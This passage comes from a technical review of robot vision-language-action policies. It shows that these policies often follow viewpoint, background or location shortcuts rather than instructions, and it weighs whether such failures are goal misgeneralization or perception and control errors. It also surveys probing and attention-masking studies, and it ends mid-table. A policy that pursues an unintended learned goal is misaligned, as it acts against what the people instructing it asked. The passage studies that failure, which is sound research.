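C_interleave adds up the proportion of shared values in each sub-dataset, for both u and v. It ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 4 (everything in common). With C = 4, raising C_interleave from 0 to 2 lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.33, and raising it to 4 lowers the limit to zero.

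The limit is correct if each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets, but it can be wrong otherwise. Suppose one laboratory films a mug in 90% of its recordings and a bowl in the rest, and independently uses the left camera in 90% and the right camera in the rest. A second laboratory has the opposite proportions. Both objects and both cameras appear in both sub-datasets, so the formula gives a limit of zero. The true value of Ī is about 0.32, and a policy that guessed the object from the camera would be right 82% of the time. The proof wrongly treats shared values as carrying no information, even when they are much more common in one sub-dataset. In practice, adding a few recordings of a shared task may leave most of the correlation in place.

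Both formulas also assume that tasks and viewpoints are independent within each sub-dataset. Xing and colleagues consider this approximately true, but their own examples show that it varies:

- In Language Table, the lighting changed from time to time without any connection to the task, so the assumption holds.
- In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people moved things in the background over the same period in which the tasks changed, so the background partly predicts the task.
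- CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks, so it behaves like several smaller sub-datasets.

### Camera angles in LIBERO

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas with LIBERO's Spatial suite, where every task is to put a bowl on a plate and the tasks differ in where the bowl starts. They removed the second bowl these scenes normally contain. Half of the training data paired one set of starting positions with one range of camera angles, and the other half paired different positions with a different range. In the test, they swapped the ranges. A policy that relied on the viewpoint would reach for a position paired with that viewpoint in training, even though the bowl was somewhere else.

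People watched the videos and gave each trial a shortcut score: 1 if the arm clearly did the task that went with the viewpoint, 0 if it attempted the instructed task, and 0.5 if the behaviour was mixed or unclear. An average of 0.5 could come from equal numbers of 1s and 0s or from mixed or unclear behaviour in every trial.

Xing and colleagues tested three policies: Diffusion Policy, which uses only images; MiniVLA, a small VLA trained from scratch; and π0, which they fine-tuned after its usual large-scale training. Widening the range of camera angles within each half and moving the two ranges closer together each reduced the shortcut in all three policies. More starting positions per half helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, which they attribute to its lack of instructions. As the data improved, the shortcut score fell before the success rate rose, so some policies stopped going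 to the wrong place before they could do the right task.

These experiments are good evidence that the arrangement of the data affects the shortcut, but the effects of diversity and disparity are harder to separate. Widening the range of angles around a fixed centre also moves its edge closer to the other range. The policy has then been trained on each task from viewpoints more like those in the test, which could improve its success even if it still chooses the task in the same way. Xing and colleagues also picked settings near the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so little can be inferred from the results about how common the shortcut is in ordinary training.

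In another experiment, MiniVLA's success on swapped combinations dropped to zero when the number of viewpoints increased from two to ten, because each of the ten tasks had its own viewpoint. Ī is 0.46 with two viewpoints and five tasks for each, and 1 with ten viewpoints and one task for each. The formula for disjoint sub-datasets would have predicted an improvement, with Ī falling to 0.30, because it assumes that tasks and viewpoints are independent within each half. A laboratory that moves its camera every time it starts a new task could cause the same problem while making its dataset look more varied.

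### Which cue the policy follows

In the spoon and Coke example, the instruction and the look of the scene were correlated, so the policies could have learned to use either. That correlation does not explain why they relied on the image. Xing and colleagues suggest that the distance between sub-datasets matters, because images from two laboratories differ more than their instructions do and a network learns large differences first.

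They support this with a linear model whose weights all start at zero. Suppose the correct output is 1 in one sub-dataset and −1 in the other, the instruction is represented by 1 or −1, and the viewpoint by 5 or −5. The first training step changes the viewpoint's weight five times as much as the instruction's. Since the viewpoint's values are also five times as large, its influence on the output grows 25 times as fast. A VLA is not linear and rescales its inputs many times, so the example makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

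### A third object filmed from both viewpoints

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 to control a real robot arm, using 20 demonstrations of putting a bag of tissues on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a bag of snacks, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When they used the left camera and asked for the snacks, or the right camera and asked for the tissues, the arm often went for the bag paired with that camera in training.

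They then added a third task, putting paper in a basket, and filmed it from both viewpoints. They call this "bridge" data because it gives the two sub-datasets an instruction in common. (It has nothing to do with the Bridge sub-dataset.)

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
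| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object eliminated the shortcut in these trials, and success rose from 0.2 to 0.75. A score of zero means that the arm always attempted the instructed task, so the remaining failures were in completing it.

This effect is stronger than the theory predicts. The new recordings are still consistent with the rule "put the paper in the basket if asked, and otherwise take the bag that matches the camera". If the paper task made up half of each camera's recordings, Ī would fall from 1 only to 0.4. Perhaps the policy now had to use the instruction in some cases, and it was simpler to use it in all of them.

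The original failures plausibly count as goal misgeneralization, because the policy had practised with both bags and both were within reach. But the shortcut score counts attempts, so it does not show how often the arm finished the wrong task. The experiment is also small, with ten trials per condition. It did not include a comparison in which π0 received the same number of extra demonstrations of the original two tasks, so some of the improvement could come from having more data.

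Later work on transfer between robots is consistent with this. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that showed different robots doing the same task in matching scenes. Adding these pairs to Open X-Embodiment data raised success by an average of 19% in simulation and 22.5% on real robots, compared with the unpaired data alone. Broad variety was enough to help with new viewpoints and appearances. For a new type of gripper or arm, variety alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came from the pairs. Yang and colleagues measured success but not how often the policy chose the wrong object, so the pairs may have taught the policy to move a different arm without affecting any shortcut.

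### Generated images instead of new recordings

Collecting bridge data takes time, and the set-up used for an existing dataset may no longer exist. For the last row of the table, Xing and colleagues instead used an image-generation model, ZeroNVS, to redraw every left-camera image as if the right camera had taken it, and the reverse. They could keep the recorded actions because moving a camera doesn't change what the arm should do. *InfiNoVA* (2026) also reuses the original instruction and action for each generated view.

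This worked less well than the third object, although in principle it should work better. It supplies exactly the missing combinations, such as the snack bag seen from the left, and would reduce Ī to zero. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that carelessly mixing real and synthetic images can corrupt what a policy learns. π0 may also have been able to distinguish the generated images from the real ones, and among the real images each camera would still have been paired with only one bag.

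Xing and colleagues also tried swapping objects in a dataset where demonstrations with a banana always used the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and those with a watermelon used the right camera and no tablecloth. Their program cut the banana out of each image, filled in the background and pasted a watermelon in its place. It then put the banana back elsewhere in the scene, so that the policy also trained on images containing both fruits. It did the same in reverse for the watermelon recordings.

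Object swapping lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in SIMPLER, where they applied it to recordings from the Bridge and RT-1 set-ups. They reported no success rates for object swapping because their simplified editing was too imprecise for a fair test of grasping. The method therefore reduces the wrong object's influence on the robot, but there is no evidence yet on how well the robot then does the right task. They have not tried either method on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, where the cost and the number of flawed images would be much greater.

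### Same recordings, different models

Xing and colleagues also support their account by citing how developers choose training data. They point out that the RT-X models were trained on only a small part of Open X-Embodiment, and that developers largely avoided the collection for π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics, using more controlled data instead. The RT-X example is weak because, as O'Neill and colleagues explain, they trained the models on all the data they had at the time and expanded the collection afterwards. π0.5 still learned shortcuts when researchers later fine-tuned it on narrow data, despite its better pretraining data.

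*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this. The researchers gave several VLAs the same recordings of two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. They repeated the test in RoboTwin, where the background colour predicted whether to put a block on the left or the right, and on a real robot, where a cup's colour predicted the side.

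SmolVLA-V1 is a variant of SmolVLA that uses an older version of its vision-language model. SmolVLA-VLM, another variant, keeps SmolVLA's vision-language model, but its action module starts from random values instead of values learned from earlier robot data. Each cell gives the percentage of trials in which the model used a shortcut, then the percentage in which it succeeded. The cue and the instruction conflicted in every trial.

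| Policy | LIBERO, viewpoint | RoboTwin, background | Real robot, cup colour | Real robot, cup colour and background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 / 10 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 77.5 | 27.5 / 47.5 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45 / 4 | 100 / 0 | 17.5 / 57.5 | 100 / 0 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17 / 4 | 100 / 0 | not tested | not tested |
| MiniVLA | 100 / 0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| π0 | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 | not tested | not tested |
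| π0.5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | not tested | not tested |

The LIBERO column is for the largest difference in viewpoint. π0 and π0.5 followed the viewpoint almost every time, while the much smaller SmolVLA never did. All three had the same data, so the data alone cannot explain the shortcut. Of the SmolVLA variants, the one with PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, was the most prone to shortcuts. The variant with Qwen2.5-VL, which scores highest of these vision-language models on general benchmarks, also took the shortcut often. A model that understands images and text better therefore does not necessarily follow instructions better once it controls a robot.

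Earlier robot training also affects whether a model takes the shortcut. SmolVLA and SmolVLA-VLM share a vision-language model and differ only in that training, yet in RoboTwin one never took the shortcut and the other always did. The difference is less certain on LIBERO. Gerigk and colleagues describe SmolVLA-VLM as free of shortcuts there, but they report a shortcut rate of 17% with a standard deviation of 28 points across three training runs, which would fit two runs with almost no shortcuts and one with many.

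SmolVLA never took the shortcut in RoboTwin, but its success rate fell from 98% on familiar combinations to 5% on swapped ones, which looks more like a capability failure than successful instruction-following. Its resistance to shortcuts also evidently depends on the cue. On the real robot, its shortcut rate rose from 0% to 27.5% when the background changed along with the cup's colour, and it went to the scene's usual place in most of the earlier tests with LIBERO's Object suite.

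Gerigk and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how well each network's later layers use the instruction to correct an early bias towards the visual cue. They propose a training method, task scrubbing, to strengthen the instruction's influence. All their tests involve only two tasks, so the models might rank differently with a dataset that covers hundreds of tasks and dozens of laboratories.

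Models also share some preferences. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained six policies on data in which each colour always appeared with one type of object. They then asked for combinations that were not on the table, such as a blue cup when the only objects were a blue star and a red cup. All six policies chose the object of the right colour more often than the object of the right type, from 59% of trials with a clear choice for OpenVLA-OFT to 79% for π0.5. No choice was correct in these trials, so they measure which cue a policy prefers, not how often it fails.

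## Telling a wrong goal from a perception or control error

If someone asks for the mug and the robot fetches a bowl, the policy may have learned the wrong goal, but it may also have failed to detect the mug or misidentified the bowl as one. A single trial rarely shows which explanation is correct, but further trials with a few planned changes to the scene and the instruction often can.

### Four explanations of one failure

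Suppose a table holds a mug, a bowl and a spoon, and nearly every demonstration in that scene was of fetching the bowl. Someone asks for the mug, and the robot fails to fetch it. In a detection error, the policy doesn't detect the mug in the camera image, perhaps because something is blocking it. In a grounding error, the policy detects both objects but links the word "mug" to the bowl. With a wrong goal, it follows some rule other than the request, such as "fetch the bowl" or "go to the bowl's usual place". In a control error, the arm goes for the mug but misses or drops it.

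These explanations predict different behaviour when an experimenter changes the scene or the request.

| Explanation | Bowl removed | Mug and bowl swapped | Spoon requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error | Does not reach the mug | Does not reach the mug, unless its old spot was hidden | Reaches the spoon |
| Grounding error ("mug" linked to the bowl) | May reach the mug | Reaches the bowl in its new place | Reaches the spoon |
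| Wrong goal: "fetch the bowl" | May reach the mug | Reaches the bowl in its new place | Reaches the bowl |
| Wrong goal: "go to the bowl's usual place" | Reaches for the empty place | Reaches the mug | Reaches the bowl |
| Control error | Touches the mug but fumbles | Touches the mug but fumbles | Touches the spoon, and may fumble |

No single column separates all five rows, so the order of the tests matters. A sensible order starts with the test that needs no new trials.

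1. Check which object the gripper touched first, separately from whether it finished the task. If it went to the mug and fumbled, this was a control error.
2. If it went to the bowl, remove the bowl and repeat the request. An arm that now fetches the mug can evidently detect and grasp it, which leaves a grounding error or a wrong goal.
3. Put the bowl back and ask for the spoon, having moved the spoon away from its training place. An arm that fetches the spoon probably had trouble only with the word "mug". If it fetches the bowl again, it is following a rule that ignores the request.
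4. Swap the mug and the bowl to find out whether the arm follows the object or the place.

After the swap, an arm that always goes to the bowl's usual place will pick up the mug. If the instruction was to pick up the mug, this will count towards the success rate even though the arm wasn't following the instruction.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows why one test is rarely enough. The researchers replaced a red apple with a red block in the same spot, and policies often grasped the block. The paper attributes this to both remembering the location and failing to tell similar objects apart. To separate the two causes, the researchers then used only new layouts, where remembering a location couldn't help. In cluttered scenes, policies still grasped conspicuous objects within reach regardless of the task, which suggests that remembered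 locations were not the only problem.

The boundary between a grounding error and a wrong goal is less firm than it appears in the table. If a policy grasps a red cube whenever someone asks for a tomato, one can describe it as mistaking the cube for a tomato or as having learned "fetch something red", and both descriptions predict the same movements. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the model be capable of the intended task and that its behaviour fit another goal, so a grounding error that persists across scenes could satisfy it.

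In practice, researchers draw the line by judgement. *APT* (2026), which proposes a new way to train VLAs, reports that π0.5 failed all 20 trials in which it had to carry out several tasks in a row. It classes 12 failures as doing the wrong subtask or switching at the wrong time, and 8 as choosing the wrong target within the right subtask. None was a purely physical failure. The 12 subtask errors are better candidates for a wrong goal than the 8 target errors, though even a badly timed switch could come from misjudging whether the previous subtask was finished.

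### Scoring the choice and the movement

Contact is a useful measure only if it excludes accidental touches. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026), which asks robots to answer questions by picking up the right block, counts a grasp only if a closed gripper lifts a block or holds it steadily for eight simulation steps. It then takes the fraction of successful grasps that picked the right block and subtracts 1/N, the fraction expected from random picking among N blocks. A policy that grasps at random therefore scores about zero. A clearly negative score means the policy is following some other cue, because random picking would not avoid the right block so reliably.

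On real robots, *Spa-Bench* (2026) records separately whether the arm did not move, took the wrong kind of object, took the wrong instance of the right kind, or chose correctly but failed to grasp. These labels describe what happened, but an experimenter still has to find out why. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly and does not label any of its 63 failed episodes a "memory failure". In 25 of them, the model declared the task complete too early, which can't be matched to any of the four explanations without further evidence.

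To call a failure goal misgeneralization, researchers also need to show that the policy is competent at some task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of agents in simple games, required agents to perform well where the intended and suspected goals called for the same behaviour, and to do well on the suspected goal where they called for different behaviour. For a robot arm, this means measuring how often it completes the usual task when asked for that task and when asked for a different one. LIBERO-CF's "biased" success rate provides the second measurement.

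### Two systems that reveal the chosen object

The output of an ordinary vision-language-action model (VLA) does not show which object it has selected. Two recent systems use a separate vision program to select the target before the policy acts, so researchers can compare the selection with what the arm does.

*FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of programs that monitor a VLA and intervene when something goes wrong. One failure was a grounding error. The instruction was to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box, but the vision program selected the bowl next to the ramekin, and the arm grasped that one successfully. Another was a control error, in which the program selected the correct bowl but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it.

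Their classification is harder to accept in other cases. When the arm takes the right bowl but sets it down on the cookie box instead of the plate, they call it an "execution" failure, even though the arm handled the bowl without fumbling. They also call it an execution failure when the arm approaches the wrong object after the vision program has chosen the right target. In one published log, the program selects the correct bowl with 0.95 confidence, the monitor then reports that the arm is approaching the wrong target, and the log lists this as an execution failure. This makes sense for deciding what to do next, since the remedy is to take over the arm. But for diagnosis, it groups one of the likelier signs of a wrong goal with errors like dropping a bowl.

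In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) studied requests for a robot to manipulate a user's own belongings among look-alikes. Their vision program tints the right object in the camera image and rewrites the request to mention the colour. Sometimes it tinted the wrong object, and the arm went to that one. The policy had followed the tinted image and rewritten request, so the mistake was not in its goal. In other trials, the program tinted the right object and the arm approached it but failed to grasp or place it.

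On their two test sets with a single camera, wrong tints account for 13.1% and 21.4% of failures, and Lee and colleagues attribute the rest to manipulation. That seems too simple given their other figures. On the first set, the robot failed in about 37% of episodes and never moved the target in about 16%. Wrong tints can account for at most 5 of those 16 percentage points. In the other 11, the program tinted the right object but the arm never moved it, and we can't tell from the published counts whether the arm missed or went for something else.

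They also tested π0 without any tinting. Asked for the user's pen holder, π0 moved the right object in 10.5% of episodes and succeeded in 8.5%. Asked for the user's straw cup, on a different robot, it moved the right object in 80.6% and succeeded in 27.8%. Both success rates are low, but the movement rates show that the robot never moved the target in most failures with the pen holder, whereas it did in most failures with the cup.

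### Approaching the right object and failing anyway

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction across 50 simulated tasks. Its test suite, INT-ACT, extends SIMPLER with unfamiliar objects, more complicated instructions and extra objects on the tabletop. The table gives the paper's results, in percent, for π0 after fine-tuning on the Bridge recordings.

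| Test | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0 | 77.8 | 47.6 |
| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 93.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Distractors added | 82.9 | 61.1 | 25.2 |
| Object described indirectly, using common knowledge | 89.5 | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| Indirect description and distractors | 38.9 | 17.2 | 10.6 |
| Average of all categories | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |

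In the first four rows, π0 nearly always approached the right object but completed the task in fewer than half of the trials. Most of these failures look like control errors, so they are weak evidence of a wrong goal even though the success rate is low.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues call the first measurement "intention", but it only requires the gripper to come within a small radius of the right object at some moment in the episode. An arm that passes over the target carrot on its way to something else also counts. The approach rate is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often the policy chose correctly.

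In the last category, by contrast, the approach itself usually fails. In one task, the instruction asked for a carrot indirectly, as the rabbit's favourite vegetable, and a toy rabbit stood on the table. π0 almost never moved a wrong object with only the toy or only the indirect wording, but did so much more often with both. In a similar task, the robot had to fetch a carton of orange juice with an orange nearby, and every model often moved a wrong object.

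A grounding error is the most natural explanation for these cases. The instruction contains a word that fits the distractor, and the scene shortcut would not lead the arm to the distractor because the experimenters had just added it. They could test this explanation by replacing the toy rabbit with an unrelated toy and keeping the indirect wording. If the arm reached for the new toy just as often, the word "rabbit" would not be the cause.

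Control also got worse in these trials. Among trials in which π0 approached the right object, it grasped the object in 79% of the original ones but only 44% of those with an indirect description and distractors. The comparison is rough because the tasks in the two categories differ, but it suggests that the same change can disturb both the choice of object and the movement.

### A test of "robust skills"

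In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that policies keep their grasping skill but lose the ability to identify which object the instruction names. In their simulated task, a robot must grasp one of five objects: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug or a marker. They generated demonstrations with trained agents that knew the exact position of every object, then varied how widely the objects were scattered.

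The experiment ran 100 episodes per condition and measured whether the gripper ended within 5 cm of the requested object, whether it grasped any object during the episode, and whether it was holding the requested object at the end.

| Policy and condition | Ended near requested object | Grasped any object | Held requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, each object in its own 4 × 6 cm region | 100% | 98% | 90% |
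| SmolVLA, each object in its own 12 × 16 cm region | 100% | 50% | 41% |
| SmolVLA, objects anywhere on the table | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| SmolVLA, one object anywhere on the table | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| SmolVLA, familiar pairs of object and region | 100% | 57% | 44% |
| SmolVLA, held-out pairs | 2% | 31% | 0% |
| π0.5, each object in its own 12 × 16 cm region | 60% | 11% | 10% |
| π0.5, objects anywhere on the table | 16% | 15% | 6% |

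The held-out object-region pairs provide their best evidence. In training, each object appeared in three of five small regions. In the test, it appeared in one of the other two, so SmolVLA had practised with every object and every region but not that combination. Success fell from 44% to 0%, yet the arm still grasped something in 31 episodes. Random choices among five objects would have been right in about 6 of them, but SmolVLA never grasped the requested object. This suggests that it was following a cue that led it away from that object.

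With familiar pairs, the arm always ended near the requested object even though that object could be in any of three regions, so the policy must have used the images to choose the region and cannot have relied on a single remembered place per object. It may have learned to recognize particular combinations of object and region, or whole arrangements of the table. It also lost some of its skill, as the share of episodes with any grasp fell from 57% to 31%.

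The other conditions do not support the claim of robust skill. With objects anywhere on the table, SmolVLA grasped something in only 12% of episodes after training on 10,000 demonstrations, and in 10% after training on 100,000. Even the 12% may overstate its skill. With two objects on the table, the rate was 4%, and Emukpere and colleagues suggest it was lower because the arm had fewer objects to run into by chance.

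Under full randomization, SmolVLA's problem is mostly a capability failure. It failed in 85% of the trials with one object, where there was no wrong object to choose. Going from one object to five lowered success by another 13 percentage points. The researchers nevertheless interpret the single-object trials as confirmation that SmolVLA can learn a general grasping skill and that its other failures come from choosing the wrong target.

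In the larger regions, the policies had trouble with grasping instead. SmolVLA always ended near the requested object but held it in only 41% of episodes. If placements were spread evenly, an arm that always went to the middle of a 12 × 16 cm region would come within 5 cm of the object only about 40% of the time, so SmolVLA was tracking the object but often failing to hold it. π0.5 grasped an object in only 11 episodes, but it held the requested one in 10 of them, so it was better at choosing objects than at grasping them. Emukpere and colleagues trained only π0.5's action module, which may have contributed to its poor results.

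Their conclusion therefore fits the held-out pairs reasonably well but fits most of the other conditions poorly. INT-ACT and this study conflict less than their titles suggest. Both contain many control errors, and the clearest errors of choice in both appear when a specific cue points to something other than the requested object.

### Can the agents-and-devices test be used on a robot arm?

Langosco and colleagues compared how well goals and devices, or fixed rules of behaviour, explain paths through a simulated 20-by-20 grid. For goals, they treated every accessible square as a possible goal with equal prior weight. They calculated how likely a walker heading to each square would be to take the observed path, allowing for some random steps, and then averaged over all the goals and all rates of randomness.

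Their devices were much simpler. Each responded only to the kind of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal), with a fixed move for each kind. They again averaged over all such devices. For the policy that walked to the goal's former location, the negative logarithm of the path's probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation. A lower value means a better explanation, and the difference favours the goal explanation by about 8 million to 1.

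The full calculation is out of reach for a robot arm, but a coarser version is possible if one records only where the gripper closes. In Chen and colleagues' test, the target moved by 10 cm, and π0.5 adjusted correctly or nearly so in 25 of 30 episodes. Suppose the goal "take the object near the usual place" predicts an adjustment 95% of the time, and the device "repeat the recorded coordinates" predicts one 5% of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

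(0.95 / 0.05)^25 × (0.05 / 0.95)^5 = 19^20 ≈ 4 × 10^25

This enormous number only rules out a poor competitor. Another rule, "move to the usual place, then steer towards whatever the wrist camera shows", predicts the same adjustments as the goal. If this rule counts as a device, the test no longer favours a goal. In the grid, the devices could not sense their position, so none could imitate a walker that finds its way to one square from anywhere. For a robot arm, the test's result would depend largely on which devices the experimenter allowed. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with goals, for which sensible prior weights are generally hard to choose.

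Experimenters can distinguish a goal from a habit without any formula by starting the arm in a new pose, blocking its path or making a grasp fail. A robot pursuing a goal should change its movements to reach the same result, while one acting from habit should move in much the same way whatever the result.

### Goals or habits

The best evidence that these policies have something like a goal comes from Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*. They trained ACT, a small imitation policy that takes no instructions, on 100 demonstrations of moving an object to a container. It succeeded in 99.7% of trials in an uncluttered scene. With three other objects of the target's colour on the table, it picked up the right object in only 39.2% of trials. When it did, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. With two extra containers of the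 right shape, it still picked up the object in 97.5% of trials but placed it correctly in only 33.9%. In each case, the added items disrupted the choice of object or container but left the rest of the routine nearly intact.

Those percentages cover trials in which the choice was right, so they don't measure how well the arm handled wrong objects. In a more direct experiment, Chavan and colleagues gave a policy a small picture of the target as an additional input. When they replaced it with a picture of a rival cup, the policy chose the rival between 35% and 91% of the time, up from at most 1%. The picture did not contain the cup's position, so the policy had to find the cup in the scene and direct its usual movements there. An input that changes the target but leaves the skill the same works much like a goal. But the researchers built that input into the policy, so the experiment doesn't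 establish that an ordinary VLA has an equivalent part.

The argument that policies follow habits is based on what they do when a movement goes wrong. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a policy that failed to grasp a bowl and then carried its empty gripper along the usual route to the plate. Another policy, told to open a drawer, went on to make a placing movement near the plate. Emukpere and colleagues watched SmolVLA make smooth, confident grasps at apparently arbitrary spots. If a policy were trying to get the bowl onto the plate, one would expect it to go back for the bowl. But a detection error could also explain the empty-gripper movement, because a policy with that goal would still continue to the plate if it could not tell that its gripper was empty.

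Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal must fit the training data as well as the intended one. Without that variety, they write, agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions, which is a reason to expect habits from narrow training. LIBERO's nearly fixed positions easily meet the second condition but may not provide enough variety to meet the first.

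*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) gives examples of stronger evidence for goals. It tests general-purpose AI models that control robots directly, with no training on the particular task. When the target was hidden, the model moved other objects out of the way to find it. When a piece of fruit was too wide for the gripper, the model pinned it against a heavier object, slid the gripper underneath and lifted it. If such a system worked around obstacles in the same way to fetch the wrong fruit, few people would object to saying it had the wrong goal.

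The VLAs in the shortcut experiments have shown nothing comparable, but Shah and colleagues' definition does not require it. π0.5 comes close to meeting the definition in the swapped-and-shifted trials, where it followed the wrong object to a new position. The policy that carried an empty gripper to the plate does not come close, because its movement no longer served any goal. Since "goal misgeneralization" describes only some of these policies' failures, an experimenter has to justify the term for each kind of failure.

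To separate goals from habits more sharply, the experimenter could wait until the arm has lifted the wrong object, then knock it out of the gripper and leave it within reach. A policy with the goal of fetching that object should turn back for it, whereas a policy acting out of habit would continue to the destination with an empty gripper. To rule out a failure to detect the drop, the experimenter would first have to check that the same policy goes back for a dropped object when it is doing the task correctly.

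## What happens inside a policy that reaches for the wrong object

When someone moves the soup and π0.5 still reaches for the soup's old location, the policy may have failed to find the soup, or it may have found it and sent the arm elsewhere. Researchers can't tell which by watching the arm, so they examine the numbers the network computes between receiving the camera image and moving the arm. Some also change those numbers to see whether the movement changes.

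A VLA divides each camera image into small patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. It represents each piece as a token, a list of numbers that every layer of the network updates. The planned movement has its own tokens, called action tokens. Information passes between tokens through attention. For each token, a layer calculates how much weight to give the other tokens, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to that token. If the token for "soup" gives a large weight to the patches that show the soup can, the network has in some sense matched the word to the object.

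### What a probe can recover

A linear probe tests whether a network's internal activations contain a piece of information, such as which object the instruction names. The experimenter freezes the network, records its activations x, and trains a linear classifier, Wx + b, to predict that information. If the classifier beats chance on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form a linear classifier can read.

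Jiang and colleagues trained probes on the averaged instruction tokens from each layer of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They asked for each of the six objects in each LIBERO scene, so the probes could not infer the requested object from the scene alone. The probes identified it almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning had not erased the request. Yet the fine-tuned policies rarely fetched the requested object. The instruction tokens include the object's name, so a probe may only be detecting the word, and its success doesn't show that the policy can find the object in the image.

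A policy can also contain information that has no effect on its movement. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, trained probes on seven VLAs, and the probes recovered an object's mass somewhat better than chance. Xu then made objects in LIBERO heavier and signalled the change in the instruction or the image. Most of the policies lifted the heavier objects much as they lifted the originals.

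A probe may even be accurate for the wrong reason. In an ordinary recording of a robot opening a drawer, the hand and the drawer move together, so a probe can estimate the drawer's position from the arm. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, tested for this by keeping the arm still and moving only the drawer. They measured the gain:

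G = (change in the predicted position) / (change in the actual position)

A gain of 1 means the prediction moves as far as the drawer does. With SmolVLA's features, the average error was only 5.6 mm on ordinary recordings, but the gain was 0.18, so the prediction would move about 18 mm if the drawer moved 100 mm. OpenVLA's features gave a gain of 0.15, and for the angle of a tap both gains were about 0.05 or less.

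Some of this weakness comes from how the probe was trained. When Kim and colleagues replaced 36 ordinary training images with controlled ones, the probe's predictions followed the drawer more closely, so the features contained more information than the first probe had used. The pattern also did not appear for a free-standing mug, where the probe was inaccurate even on ordinary recordings. Still, a low error on ordinary recordings is weak evidence that a policy tracks an object. Jiang and colleagues avoided this particular problem by varying the request within each scene.

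### Where attention goes

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action tokens by combining the attention weights with the size of what each token adds. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin. They conclude that instructions contribute weakly to the movement.

A small share does not necessarily mean a small influence, however. In their random-sentence tests, π0.5 lost about a third of its successes on both LIBERO's Object suite and the standard version of RoboTwin, although the instruction's share was about 15 times smaller on RoboTwin. The measure also attributes information to the last token it passed through, so it counts instruction information as visual if π0.5's image tokens receive it before the action tokens use them, as can happen.

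Zhang and colleagues tested whether attention from an object's name follows the object when it moves. They compared the attention on the image patches showing the object with the average over the whole image. For nine moved objects, π0.5's attention from the object's name was 6.4 times the average, but 1.3 times when the instruction named a different object. For π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average even when the instruction named the right object.

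The three π models all start from PaliGemma, a vision-language model in which attention from an object's name follows the object when it is moved. After large-scale robot training, π0.5 still had this ability, but π0 and π0-FAST had lost it. LIBERO's narrow demonstrations cannot have caused this loss, because it happened before the models were fine-tuned on them.

BBQ sauce appears to be an exception to this. When Jiang and colleagues changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, π0.5's attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked that up. Zhang and colleagues compared five objects in detail and found that π0.5's attention picked out the alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice by name, but not the BBQ sauce.

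These measurements help show whether the arm mistakes whatever stands in the soup's old place for the soup. In scenes where only the request changed, π0.5's attention from the name was 4.5 times the average on the requested object and 2.3 times the average on the object in its training place. The policy mostly matched the name to the right object, with some confusion, which makes a simple misidentification less likely. However, attention alone does not show how the policy used the match.

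The low figures for the other models may also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues averaged over all layers and all heads (the units that calculate attention in parallel), which could have hidden a single head that located the object.

### Blocking one route at a time

To find out what drives the arm, Zhang and colleagues used masking, which sets chosen attention weights to zero so that one group of tokens cannot attend to another. An instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. In the image route, image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the direct route, action tokens attend to the instruction itself.

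They blocked each route in tests where the requested object had swapped places with another. The table gives counts of where the gripper first closed in 200 episodes. The first column of counts uses their stricter criterion, which excludes two tasks where the requested object had moved to the suite's other training place.

| Route blocked in π0.5 | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
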